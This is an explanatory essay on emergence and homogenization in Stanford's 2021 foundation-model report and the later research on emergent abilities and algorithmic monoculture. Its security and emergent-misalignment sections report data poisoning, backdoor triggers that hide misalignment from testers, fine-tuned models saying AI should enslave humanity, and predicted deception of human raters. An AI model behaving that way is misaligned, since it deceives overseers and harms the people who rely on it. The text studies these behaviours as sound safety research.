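# Emergence and homogenization in Stanford's 2021 report on foundation models

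## What the report said and how its argument runs

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains once on broad data and that the developer or others then adapt to many different tasks. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in August 2021. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, summed up the significance of such models in two words, emergence and homogenization. By emergence they meant behaviour that arises from training without anyone having built it in. By homogenization they meant that many applications had come to use the same methods and, increasingly, the same few models. Their central warning combines the two. If many products depend on one model, and nobody fully knows what that model will do, a single hidden fault could appear in all of them.

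### Origins

The report began with an informal group of Stanford students, faculty and researchers that formed in March 2021. Some worked on AI, some wanted to apply it in medicine or law, and others came from ethics or economics. They found large gaps in their understanding of one another's subjects, including how the technology works and how companies develop it. Percy Liang, a computer scientist, came up with the report's framing and led the writing with Rishi Bommasani. More than a hundred people wrote its 26 sections. Each section lists its own authors, and the report includes a note that not every author holds every view in it. Partly for that reason, the key words sometimes differ slightly in meaning between sections.

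Stanford released the report together with a new research centre, the Center for Research on Foundation Models. In its 18 August announcement, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counted more than 175 researchers from over ten departments.

GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI unveiled in 2020, was part of the motive. Liang recalled in Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022) that the model had surprised him. It was trained to predict the next piece of text, yet it could answer questions, summarize documents, translate and hold a conversation. Liang's first plan for the centre was to build a copy of it. Access was another concern, because companies held most of the computing power and engineering skill needed to train such a model. OpenAI let outsiders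 use GPT-3 only through its own servers, so academics could not take the model apart or try building it differently.

### How developers make a foundation model

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) explains that a traditional machine-learning model is built for one problem, and a sufficiently different problem requires a new model. Foundation models instead split the work into two phases.

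In the first phase, pretraining, the developer trains the model on a practice task, often one that is useful only because the model learns something reusable from it. In older work on computer vision, the task was to label photographs, and people had to supply the correct labels first, which cost money and limited the amount of data. Self-supervised learning takes the answers from the data itself. Google's language model BERT learned by predicting words that its developers had blanked out of sentences (the report's example is "I like ___ sprouts"), and GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word. Any text works for these tasks, so developers could train on text from across the web. Faster chips also helped, as did the Transformer, a network design that makes good use of them.

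The second step is adaptation, in which someone adapts the pretrained model to a particular use. One way is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of examples from the task. With GPT-3, a written instruction, called a prompt, could be enough. A working product usually needs more, such as filters for offensive text or rules about what the system may output.

In their section on theory, Bommasani and colleagues write the two phases as two optimization problems. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets (GPT-3 has 175 billion of them), and let L_pre(θ) be the model's average error on the practice task. Pretraining looks for the parameters that make this error as small as possible:

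θ_FM = argmin over θ of L_pre(θ)

Adaptation then looks for a second set of parameters, γ, that makes the error on the real task as small as possible, with θ_FM already given:

γ_task = argmin over γ of L_adapt(γ, θ_FM)

What γ contains depends on the method. It may be a small add-on that leaves the pretrained model unchanged, or it may cover the whole network, with θ_FM as the starting point. In both cases the formula includes θ_FM, which is the same for every application built on that base. The scheme does not cover prompting, because prompting changes no parameters and the application runs the base model directly.

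The name "foundation model" refers to this unfinished state. Bommasani and Liang explained the choice in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a reply to early comments on the report. "Language model" was too narrow, since some of these models work with images or proteins. After weeks of debate, and a tournament between candidates such as "platform model" and "pluripotent model", the centre chose "foundation" because a foundation comes first and is of little use until somebody builds on it. In an interview with Tech Monitor, Liang compared the models to the foundation of a house. He and Bommasani also preferred "foundation" to "foundational" because one can speak of a shaky foundation, and they thought the existing ones were shaky.

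Ernest Davis of New York University told Tech Monitor that the name "foundation models" promised more than the models delivered. Jitendra Malik of Berkeley called them "castles in the air" because nothing connects their language to the world it describes. Liang mostly agreed that the models lacked real understanding. The objection does little to weaken the report's warning and may strengthen it, because a model's lack of understanding is another reason to worry about how much depends on it.

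### The two words

The report defines emergence as meaning that "the behavior of a system is implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". The behaviour comes out of training and isn't written as code. Taken literally, the definition requires neither a large model nor a sudden change, and Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, objected that it fits a self-organizing system better than it fits emergence. The next clause introduces the idea of surprise. In the 2021 wording that Steinhardt quoted, emergence is a source of anxiety about "unintended" consequences. The revised report has "unanticipated" instead, which changes the meaning because people can easily anticipate a consequence they don't intend.

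The report defines homogenization as the "consolidation of methodologies" for building machine-learning systems for many different purposes. Two hospitals that separately train the same kind of network, each on its own records, fit this definition, though neither inherits anything from the other. Applications inherit defects once consolidation has gone so far that they share an actual model. In their October reply, Bommasani and Liang described homogenization more narrowly, writing that "the same few models are repeatedly reused as the basis for many applications". The report's section on ethics uses the word differently, to mean the consistent mistreatment of the same individuals by many systems.

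Bommasani and colleagues describe the last thirty years of AI as a steady increase in both emergence and homogenization, and show the stages in a figure near the start of the report.

| Stage | What emerges from training | What becomes uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (from the 1990s) | How to perform the task | The learning algorithm, such as logistic regression |
| Deep learning (from about 2010) | The high-level features used for prediction | The architecture, such as convolutional neural networks |
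| Foundation models (from the end of 2018) | Advanced functions, such as in-context learning | The model itself, such as GPT-3 |

Before machine learning, programmers specified how to solve a task. Learning algorithms work that out from examples, but for photographs or sentences, experts still had to write code that turned the raw input into useful features, such as the edges and corners in a picture. Deep neural networks learn these features from the raw input. Foundation models also develop abilities that nobody set out to train. The report's main example is in-context learning, in which GPT-3 takes on a new task from a prompt alone. Its predecessor GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had shown only glimpses of this ability, and according to the report, nobody had anticipated it.

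BERT is the report's main example of homogenization. Before 2019, self-supervised training of language models was one specialty among several in language research. By 2021, almost all the best systems in the field were adapted from BERT or a few similar models, including RoBERTa, BART and T5. None of these is a leading model today, but the argument concerns the shift to building on a few shared models. Teams that adapt BERT share everything it learned, including anything it learned wrongly, as well as an algorithm.

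### The argument in steps

The reasoning that joins the two words takes up roughly a paragraph of the report's introduction, and the authors do not number its steps. Written out, it has three premises:

1. Developers adapt many applications from a few foundation models.
2. An adapted model inherits the defects of the model underneath it.
3. The capabilities and flaws of a foundation model emerge in training, so nobody knows all of them in advance.

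*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* concludes that "aggressive homogenization through these models is risky business", because relying heavily on them could cause failures that many applications share and that nobody can foresee.

The report has good evidence for its first premise in research and thinner evidence in products. Google Search used BERT as one of its signals, and VentureBeat reported that GPT-3 was running in more than 300 apps by the time of the launch. The rest was partly a forecast based on incentives, since a model that works well on many tasks is cheaper to reuse than to replace.

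The argument depends most on its second premise, which the report words inconsistently. The strongest version is that "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models", but elsewhere the report says only that AI systems "might inherit" the same biases. It also allows that a base model capable of toxic output could be tolerable if the application built on it takes precautions, and that developers may be able to remove a bad behaviour during each adaptation. The premise is best read as a claim that adapted models inherit flaws unless someone intervenes. Experiments would be needed to show how often that happens, and the report mostly lacked them.

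The report's section on AI safety gives more detail on the third premise. People can put a general model to more uses than anyone could list, so checking the planned uses is not enough. Abilities also change in unexpected ways as models grow. Even at a fixed size, a single model's abilities are hard to determine. GPT-3 became much better at addition once users put commas into the numbers, and small changes in the wording of a prompt could have large effects on other tasks. Nobody can try every prompt, so it is difficult to say with confidence that a given model cannot do something.

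Secrecy is another source of ignorance, since a developer may know things that its customers do not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates companies on what they disclose, found them most opaque about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens after a model's release. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

Without the third premise, there would still be shared failures, but engineers could in principle list and repair them before anyone built on the model. The third premise rules this out. It also brings emergence into an argument that would otherwise be about homogenization alone.

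### Attacks, failing backups and faulty parts

The report's section on security describes the danger most concretely. Bommasani and colleagues compare a foundation model to an operating system, because many programs depend on it and an attacker who breaks it can reach them all. They call the model a single point of failure, meaning a component whose fault brings down or corrupts everything that depends on it. One method of attack is data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious examples in the training data. Liang told Tech Monitor that anyone can put a piece of text or code on the internet, and that an organization training a foundation model "will happily scrape it".

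An attacker may need to poison very little training data to corrupt a model. The report cites Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis, who showed that a targeted attack on models in the style of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text, could succeed by altering as few as two out of three million training examples. Schuster and colleagues got a code-completion system based on GPT-2 to suggest insecure code after planting a few malicious files. Neither study followed the corruption through a range of separately adapted applications, and the report says only that poisoning "might" affect them all.

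A shared model can also put privacy at risk. If a company pretrains a model on private data and the model memorizes some of it, every application built on that model could leak it. Central hosting creates separate risks. Customers who adapted GPT-3 had to send their data, some of it potentially sensitive, to OpenAI's servers, so they all had to trust one firm. An attack that overwhelmed the provider could also cut off service to all its customers at once.

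The section on AI safety considers what could happen if one model were used in several critical functions, such as weapons, energy and agriculture. The report concedes that the models of 2021 may have been far from posing such risks. The risk it describes is correlated failure. A model learns statistical associations in training, and if one of them stops holding in unfamiliar conditions, the model can fail wherever it is used, including in the failsafes meant to catch the first error. For example, if three systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year and fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in a million. If a single shared fault causes every failure and always disables all three, the chance is one in a hundred. The backups then give no protection, even though the expected number of failures is the same in both cases.

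The report's section on ethics compared a flawed foundation model to a badly made part that goes into many cars or aircraft. The comparison captures how the damage spreads, but a foundation model's weaknesses are harder to predict and trace than a part's. An engineer usually knows what a part is for and can test it against that purpose, while developers train a foundation model without any particular task in view, and its inner workings are hard to interpret. The report concluded that developers of foundation models owe a greater duty of care than developers of ordinary models. It also noted that nothing like a recall system existed, so people who found a problem in an adapted model had no automatic way to tell the developer of the base model. It proposed public reporting channels, along with labels that would let those affected trace a problem to its source. Complaints about different products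 could then reveal a common fault in the base model.

### The case for a shared base

Bommasani and colleagues saw advantages as well as drawbacks in homogenization. An improvement to one foundation model can benefit every application that uses it, and fields with little data of their own, such as medicine, may gain the most. For example, a hospital may need far fewer confidential records if it adapts a model pretrained on public data.

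The report applies the same reasoning to security, where it describes the foundation model as a "choke point", a single place where a defence protects everything behind it. Applications can inherit the base model's strengths as well as its weaknesses. The report cites evidence that a model trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it, can keep that resistance after adaptation to another task. Operating systems, databases and web browsers are in the same position. They are prime targets because so much depends on them, but they can also draw on far greater resources for defence than any one application could.

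This reply relies on the second premise as much as the warning does. The more an adapted model inherits from its base, the larger both the shared danger and the shared protection are. The third premise makes the warning stronger than the reply, because a developer can only repair a flaw that somebody has found. A customer with a separately fine-tuned copy also has to adapt the repaired model again to benefit from the repair.

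In 2021, evidence was mixed on whether foundation models were more robust. CLIP and a standard image classifier both reached 76 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled photographs, but CLIP was 35 per cent more accurate on a version of the test that used sketches. Broad training therefore seemed to help considerably with unfamiliar inputs. However, the report found that scale did little to help models withstand inputs an attacker had designed to do the most harm, which are the inputs that matter most for a security choke point.

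In October 2021, after two months of debate about the report, Bommasani and Liang wrote for Stanford HAI that the current trajectory of foundation models "is not inevitable". They called consolidation a double-edged sword and asked for changes in how developers collect data, wider access to the models, and less concentration of power in large technology companies. The report's ethics section had similarly suggested, in discussing homogenization, that developers could broaden the range of perspectives in their data and in the models' output.

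This hope is hard to reconcile fully with the report's account of incentives. The report predicted that the cost of entry would keep rising until even well-funded start-ups struggled to compete, and it said that no single company had much reason to create an open, decentralized alternative. It suggested instead that public money pay for computing that universities could share, as it had for the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider.

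## Emergence: undesigned, unexpected or sudden

In the Stanford report, emergence meant behaviour that training induces without anyone constructing it. People also use the word for behaviour that nobody expected, and for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. The same ability sometimes fits all three meanings, which makes them easy to confuse, but different evidence is relevant to each.

GPT-3's in-context learning, the main example that Bommasani and colleagues gave, was both undesigned and unexpected. Many undesigned skills are less surprising. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes to predict text and tested them on 12 sets of questions as they trained. On eight of the sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose smoothly from the start as the models got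 better at prediction. Nobody designed the models' skill at trivia, but someone who saw the first half of the curve could have roughly predicted the rest.

An ability can also appear suddenly when developers have trained for it. Google researchers fine-tuned models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions, and the method helped only in models with about 40 million parameters or more. A sudden change can also be predictable, as when ice melts abruptly at a known temperature. A developer who trains a model to play chess may be surprised at how strong it gets, even after watching it improve steadily.

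Scientists in other fields separate these ideas too. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) reviews uses of the term from physics to sociology. He defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the whole has it and the parts do not. He says nobody has established that unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for such novelty.

### Steinhardt's commentary

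Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, responded to the report in October 2021. He thought it had picked the two most important themes but had not followed them to their conclusions. He objected that its definition of emergence described self-organizing systems, such as economies, which tend to produce emergence but are not the same thing. He reserved the word for qualitative changes that come from varying a quantity, an idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Melting ice counts, although ice is a simple system, and so does GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared with only a 30-fold increase in model size. Power and colleagues had found that similar skills could appear when they trained a model for longer.

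Steinhardt concluded that new behaviours would keep appearing, some of them quickly, and he named hacking and deception as two that he expected. Hacking could enable new kinds of misuse before anyone had time to respond. Deception could arise because developers were increasingly training models on human ratings, and a model can earn a good rating by misleading the rater. Better planning and more awareness of its surroundings would make a model more able to do so. Neither behaviour would have to be designed, and Steinhardt anticipated both, although he could not say when they would appear.

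He also argued that homogenization creates inertia. Foundation models rely on enormous collections of text, images and code that are hard to change, and developers had not fixed even well-known faults such as harmful stereotypes. Steinhardt estimated that new capabilities took between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a technology. By the time a problem became obvious, society might have built machine learning based on years of subtly flawed data into its infrastructure, and starting again would not be feasible. He compared the task to fixing a rocket during take-off, and recommended thinking a decade ahead. Researchers could forecast progress, look for dangerous behaviours in existing systems, and work on detecting anomalies and aligning models with human values.

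The report's concern is that a shared model spreads a flaw nobody has found. Steinhardt's commentary raises a different concern, that dependence on the same models and data also keeps a flaw in place after people have found it. Better testing would help with the first problem but much less with the second.

### Emergent abilities

The narrower and now more familiar sense comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, including Bommasani and Liang. The group adapted its general definition of emergence from Steinhardt and called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They argued that nobody could therefore predict such an ability just by extending the trend from smaller models. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it.

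Arithmetic is a standard example. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite results for three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Wei and colleagues put the start of the rise at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 but at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task. They expected better data to lower the threshold.

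Experts' expectations also proved inaccurate for another test, Word in Context, which measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without such a change.

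Wei and colleagues dropped the requirement that an ability be undesigned. Their list includes eight-digit addition and following written instructions, both of which researchers had fine-tuned models to do. An ability can therefore be emergent in their sense but not in the report's. The reverse is true of answering trivia, because models improved at it smoothly.

### Does the jump come from the metric?

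In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. A language model produces its output in tokens, small pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. A researcher could instead count the wrong tokens, which average 5(1 − p) per answer.

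| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

As the chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the score for whole answers rises about tenfold. A graph of whole answers seems to show an ability appearing suddenly, while a graph of wrong tokens shows steady progress, even though the model's outputs are the same in both. The paper acknowledges that real tokens are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduced the shape of the published curves.

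They tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when scored by whole answers, but improved smoothly when scored by the number of edits needed to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on whole answers, so their earlier apparent zeros came partly from tests too short to detect rare successes. Having few models to compare also matters, because the jump in addition from 8 to 80 per cent is between two models that differ 13-fold in size, with none in between.

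On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with a measure that uses the probability given to each option, the jumps in its scores disappeared.

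Wei and colleagues had already noted that an exact-match score could hide gradual gains, and had found such gains on six tasks, but they doubted that this was the full explanation. The 2023 results make it a good explanation for many of the best-known cases, and show that a sharp curve does not imply a sharp change inside the model. The results do not show that anyone designed the abilities. GPT-3's skill at addition was a by-product of training it to predict text, however smoothly that skill grew. An exact-match score can also be the measure that matters in use, since a single wrong digit makes an invoice wrong.

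### Jumps that survive a smooth metric

Some sharp changes remain when researchers switch to a finer-grained measure. Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss, their average error in predicting text, instead of by size. On four of the 12 question sets, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the threshold also appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so this is better evidence that improvement starts late than that it happens suddenly.

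Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how chance affects training. A network starts from random numbers, which vary with the random seed. The team trained small models on additions of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit additions. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned a general method and a group that mostly failed. More runs succeeded as the models grew, so the average score rose fairly smoothly, while the most common score jumped. Someone who trains one model at each size, as developers of large models usually do, may see a sudden breakthrough or a steady rise depending on the seeds.

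The split remained when the team replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error. They found a similar pattern in a language model, Qwen2.5. They could not afford to train it from scratch 80 times, so they reset its last layers to random values and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10 per cent exam questions, some copies of the half-billion-parameter version failed to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while others scored at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All the copies of a model three times the size reached about that level or better. Much of this jump came from learning how to answer, a rather modest new ability.

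Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, identified a mechanism for sudden emergence in attention, the part of a Transformer that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one. They tested models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size, on continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct number stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the same model. The timing of this jump varied with the seed and was earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smallest models never learned the task. Copying the attention patterns of a few components from the later version into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement.

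The measure here is a probability, so the scoring cannot have created the jump. The models are small and the tasks are simple, and the change happens during training rather than between model sizes. Still, the experiments make it hard to argue that all sudden change is a mirage. The average over many training runs can be smooth even when individual runs change abruptly, and a company that releases one model is releasing the result of a single run.

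### The objection from complexity science

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think this dispute is about the wrong thing. In complexity science, emergence means that a system has reorganized in a way that allows a shorter description to predict its behaviour without the underlying details. An engineer, for example, can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and mass without tracking each molecule. The change need not be sudden or surprising. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find new, simpler structures inside the network and connect them to what the model can do. A high test score alone would not be enough, but the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found may be a small example.

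Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems by where their complexity comes from. They use "knowledge-out" for emergence in systems such as molecules, where simple parts and rules produce complicated patterns, and "knowledge-in" for systems such as brains, economies and language models, which take in structured information from a complicated environment. They argue that ordinary words such as "learning" and "compression" are enough to describe most of what language models do. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík disagrees, arguing in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that the abilities are emergent in the full sense, because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single artificial neurons.

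A hospital that relies on a faulty model has the same problem whichever side is right. But the criticism usefully corrects the idea that undesigned abilities come from nowhere. Web text contains sums, computer code and lies, so someone who knows what is in the training data has at least some basis for guessing what a model may learn from it.

### Emergent misalignment

Undesigned behaviour can also come from a small amount of further training, without changing the model's size. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an "unexpected phenomenon" that they had first reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a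 selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity.

The wider misbehaviour depended on the apparent purpose of the code. It did not appear when the team changed the examples so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. In another experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger was present. The model was misaligned only with the trigger, so a tester who did not know about the trigger would have missed the misalignment.

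Later work has made the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate was only 6 per cent on 48 questions the original team had fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly available models showed it consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and size correlated with susceptibility across the models (r = 0.67). Scale therefore matters as a condition that makes a model vulnerable to narrow training. The misbehaviour also appeared late in training. In one run, a model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps and still behaved no worse than a copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs with the effect, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill.

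The effect may also be partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The cause is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three candidates: a misaligned persona already latent in the model, the intent implied by the training examples, and properties of the training process itself. It also cites evidence that measured misalignment varies substantially with the choice of judge or threshold, a problem similar to the one Schaeffer identified.

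Where this flaw arose matters for the report's argument. GPT-4o did not show the behaviour before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning examples did not contain it. Neither testing the foundation model alone nor checking the fine-tuning data for openly hostile statements would have revealed it.

### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

Whether an ability is unexpected depends partly on how well people can forecast, and they have become better at it, helped by smooth measures. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a testbed for choosing between sets of training data. In DataDecide, measures based on the probability of the right answer made results on five benchmarks more than 80 per cent predictable from models that used 0.01 per cent of the target computing power.

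Developers often want to forecast the plain percentage of correct answers, and small models that all score near zero show no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, a group at Stanford that includes Liang, got round this by giving the models help. One method shows a model the first part of a worked solution. Another shows the solution with some of the words hidden, and a third lets a stronger model influence each token. Small models then score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help. In its simplest form, the relationship the team fitted is:

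accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The three β values come from fitting the curve to the small models. To forecast how a large model will perform without help, the researchers enter its C and set H to zero. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling.

The team forecast the target model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to within 3 percentage points, using models with at most a thousandth of its training compute. The true score was 25.9 per cent, and a standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. Chance in training still affected the forecasts, and the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the team used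 one seed for each model size instead of several. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) argues that researchers can even predict when a capability will appear for an individual seed.

These results weaken the 2022 claim that nobody can predict emergent abilities from smaller models, but only for abilities someone has already thought to test. Van Adrichem and colleagues needed a benchmark with a verified solution to every problem, and no such benchmark exists for a flaw nobody has imagined.

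### What the report's argument depends on

The report's third premise was that capabilities and flaws emerge in training, so nobody knows all of them in advance. This premise concerns what people know, so it does not require capabilities or flaws to appear suddenly. A bias that grows a little with each larger model can spread to every application if nobody measures it. Sudden changes are harder to anticipate because tests on smaller models give less warning, but the premise would hold even if every jump resulted from the choice of metric.

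Undesigned behaviour has no specification to check the model against, which helps to explain why people don't know how the model will behave, but they can still find out early. GPT-3's in-context learning was a surprise, yet researchers had noticed it by the time outsiders could build on the model. The premise therefore depends on behaviour being unexpected in a fairly strict sense, with some flaws still unknown when other people start to build on the model.

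## Homogenization: shared methods, shared models, shared outcomes

In the Stanford report, "homogenization" can mean that developers use the same methods, that they build on the same models, or that many systems mistreat the same people.

Shared methods, shared models and shared outcomes do not guarantee one another. Hiring managers who share a prejudice can reject the same applicants without any software, and two companies that adapt one model for different purposes may make different mistakes. Whether shared methods or models lead to shared outcomes is therefore an empirical question.

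Shared methods can do harm even if nobody is treated badly. Nic Fishman and Leif Hancox-Li argued in 2022 that the field's convergence on one architecture, the Transformer, puts knowledge at risk because it reduces the diversity of methods, and because early choices can lock researchers into a path that is hard to leave.

The report's ethics section drew on "The Algorithmic Leviathan", by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. They argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral concern by itself. An applicant whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can apply to another. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, one arbitrary rule can shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities.

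### How a better algorithm can leave two firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. People usually explain the danger by comparing it to farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every field has the same plant. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock.

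In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates and hires the highest-ranked one still available. To rank them, it can use its own judgement, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.5 if the firm uses its own judgement and by 0.46 if it uses the algorithm. The best candidate then comes first 57 per cent of the time with the firm's own judgement and 60 per cent with the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

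| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each ends up with 1.236, when it could have had 1.241.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the runner-up from a list that may be wrong. If it used its own judgement, it would get a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. After making its first choice, the committee can hire the next person on its list or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. In their model, meeting again is better on average.

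They proved that however accurate the firms' own judgement is, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose and that would lower the total value of the people they hire. The proof assumes that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. The theorem shows that harm is possible, but not that it is large. In the example the harm is less than half a per cent, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it.

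### Measuring whether the same people lose out

Kleinberg and Raghavan looked at the quality of the employers' choices. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people on the other side. They extended "monoculture" to cover similar algorithms, such as ones with the same training data, and introduced the term outcome homogenization for the same people or groups getting bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure for individuals is:

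H = (share of people whom every decision-maker fails) ÷ (product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates)

Suppose two employers each reject 40 per cent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, of applicants will be rejected by both. If 24 per cent are in fact rejected by both, H is 24/16, or 1.5. An H of 1 means the overlap is what would be expected if the decisions were independent. The maximum H in this example is 2.5, when the two employers reject exactly the same people.

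The division stops employers from scoring badly simply because they reject a lot of people, but it can also make a rare problem look large. If two systems each fail 1 per cent of people and half of those are the same people, H is 50, although only one person in 200 is failed by both. A high value also doesn't show that anyone was treated unfairly, since employers who need the same skills will turn down many of the same applicants whatever method they use.

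Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test their component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with shared components fail the same people more often. On three algorithmic fairness datasets, shared training data reliably raised H, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups.

Shared foundation models gave mixed results, which surprised the team. They adapted CLIP for image tasks and RoBERTa for text tasks, and found that homogenization depended heavily on the adaptation method. Linear probing, which trains only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged base model, consistently produced more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning, which can change the whole network. Knowing that two products share a base model is therefore not enough to predict how much their failures will overlap.

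Later theoretical work helps explain why the effects of shared data are hard to avoid. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that do not all fail the same person. They distinguish failures caused by randomness in training from those caused by the data. Retraining with different random choices can help with the first kind, but it does not help a person unlike anyone in the data, because every model then lacks the same evidence.

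Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to some unusual group. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of missing the group entirely, and a sample of 5,000 has a chance of less than 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a developer can reduce the chance that all the models fail such a person only by using more data. To reduce that chance to γ, the developer must multiply the size of the dataset by a factor that grows with log(1/γ).

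### Four million job applications

Many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors, so hiring is a natural place to look for these effects. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of one vendor, pymetrics, which assesses applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

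The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of processing. For each role, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The classifier then recommended some applicants based on how they had played, and employers were unlikely to look at the others. The study concerns the effects of employers sharing a vendor and its data. It bears only indirectly on the Stanford report's argument because the classifiers were not foundation models.

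Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4 per cent, or about 21, got no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce. That group is small, but the excess appeared at every number of applications the team examined, including among the nearly 36,000 people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent of whom got no recommendation.

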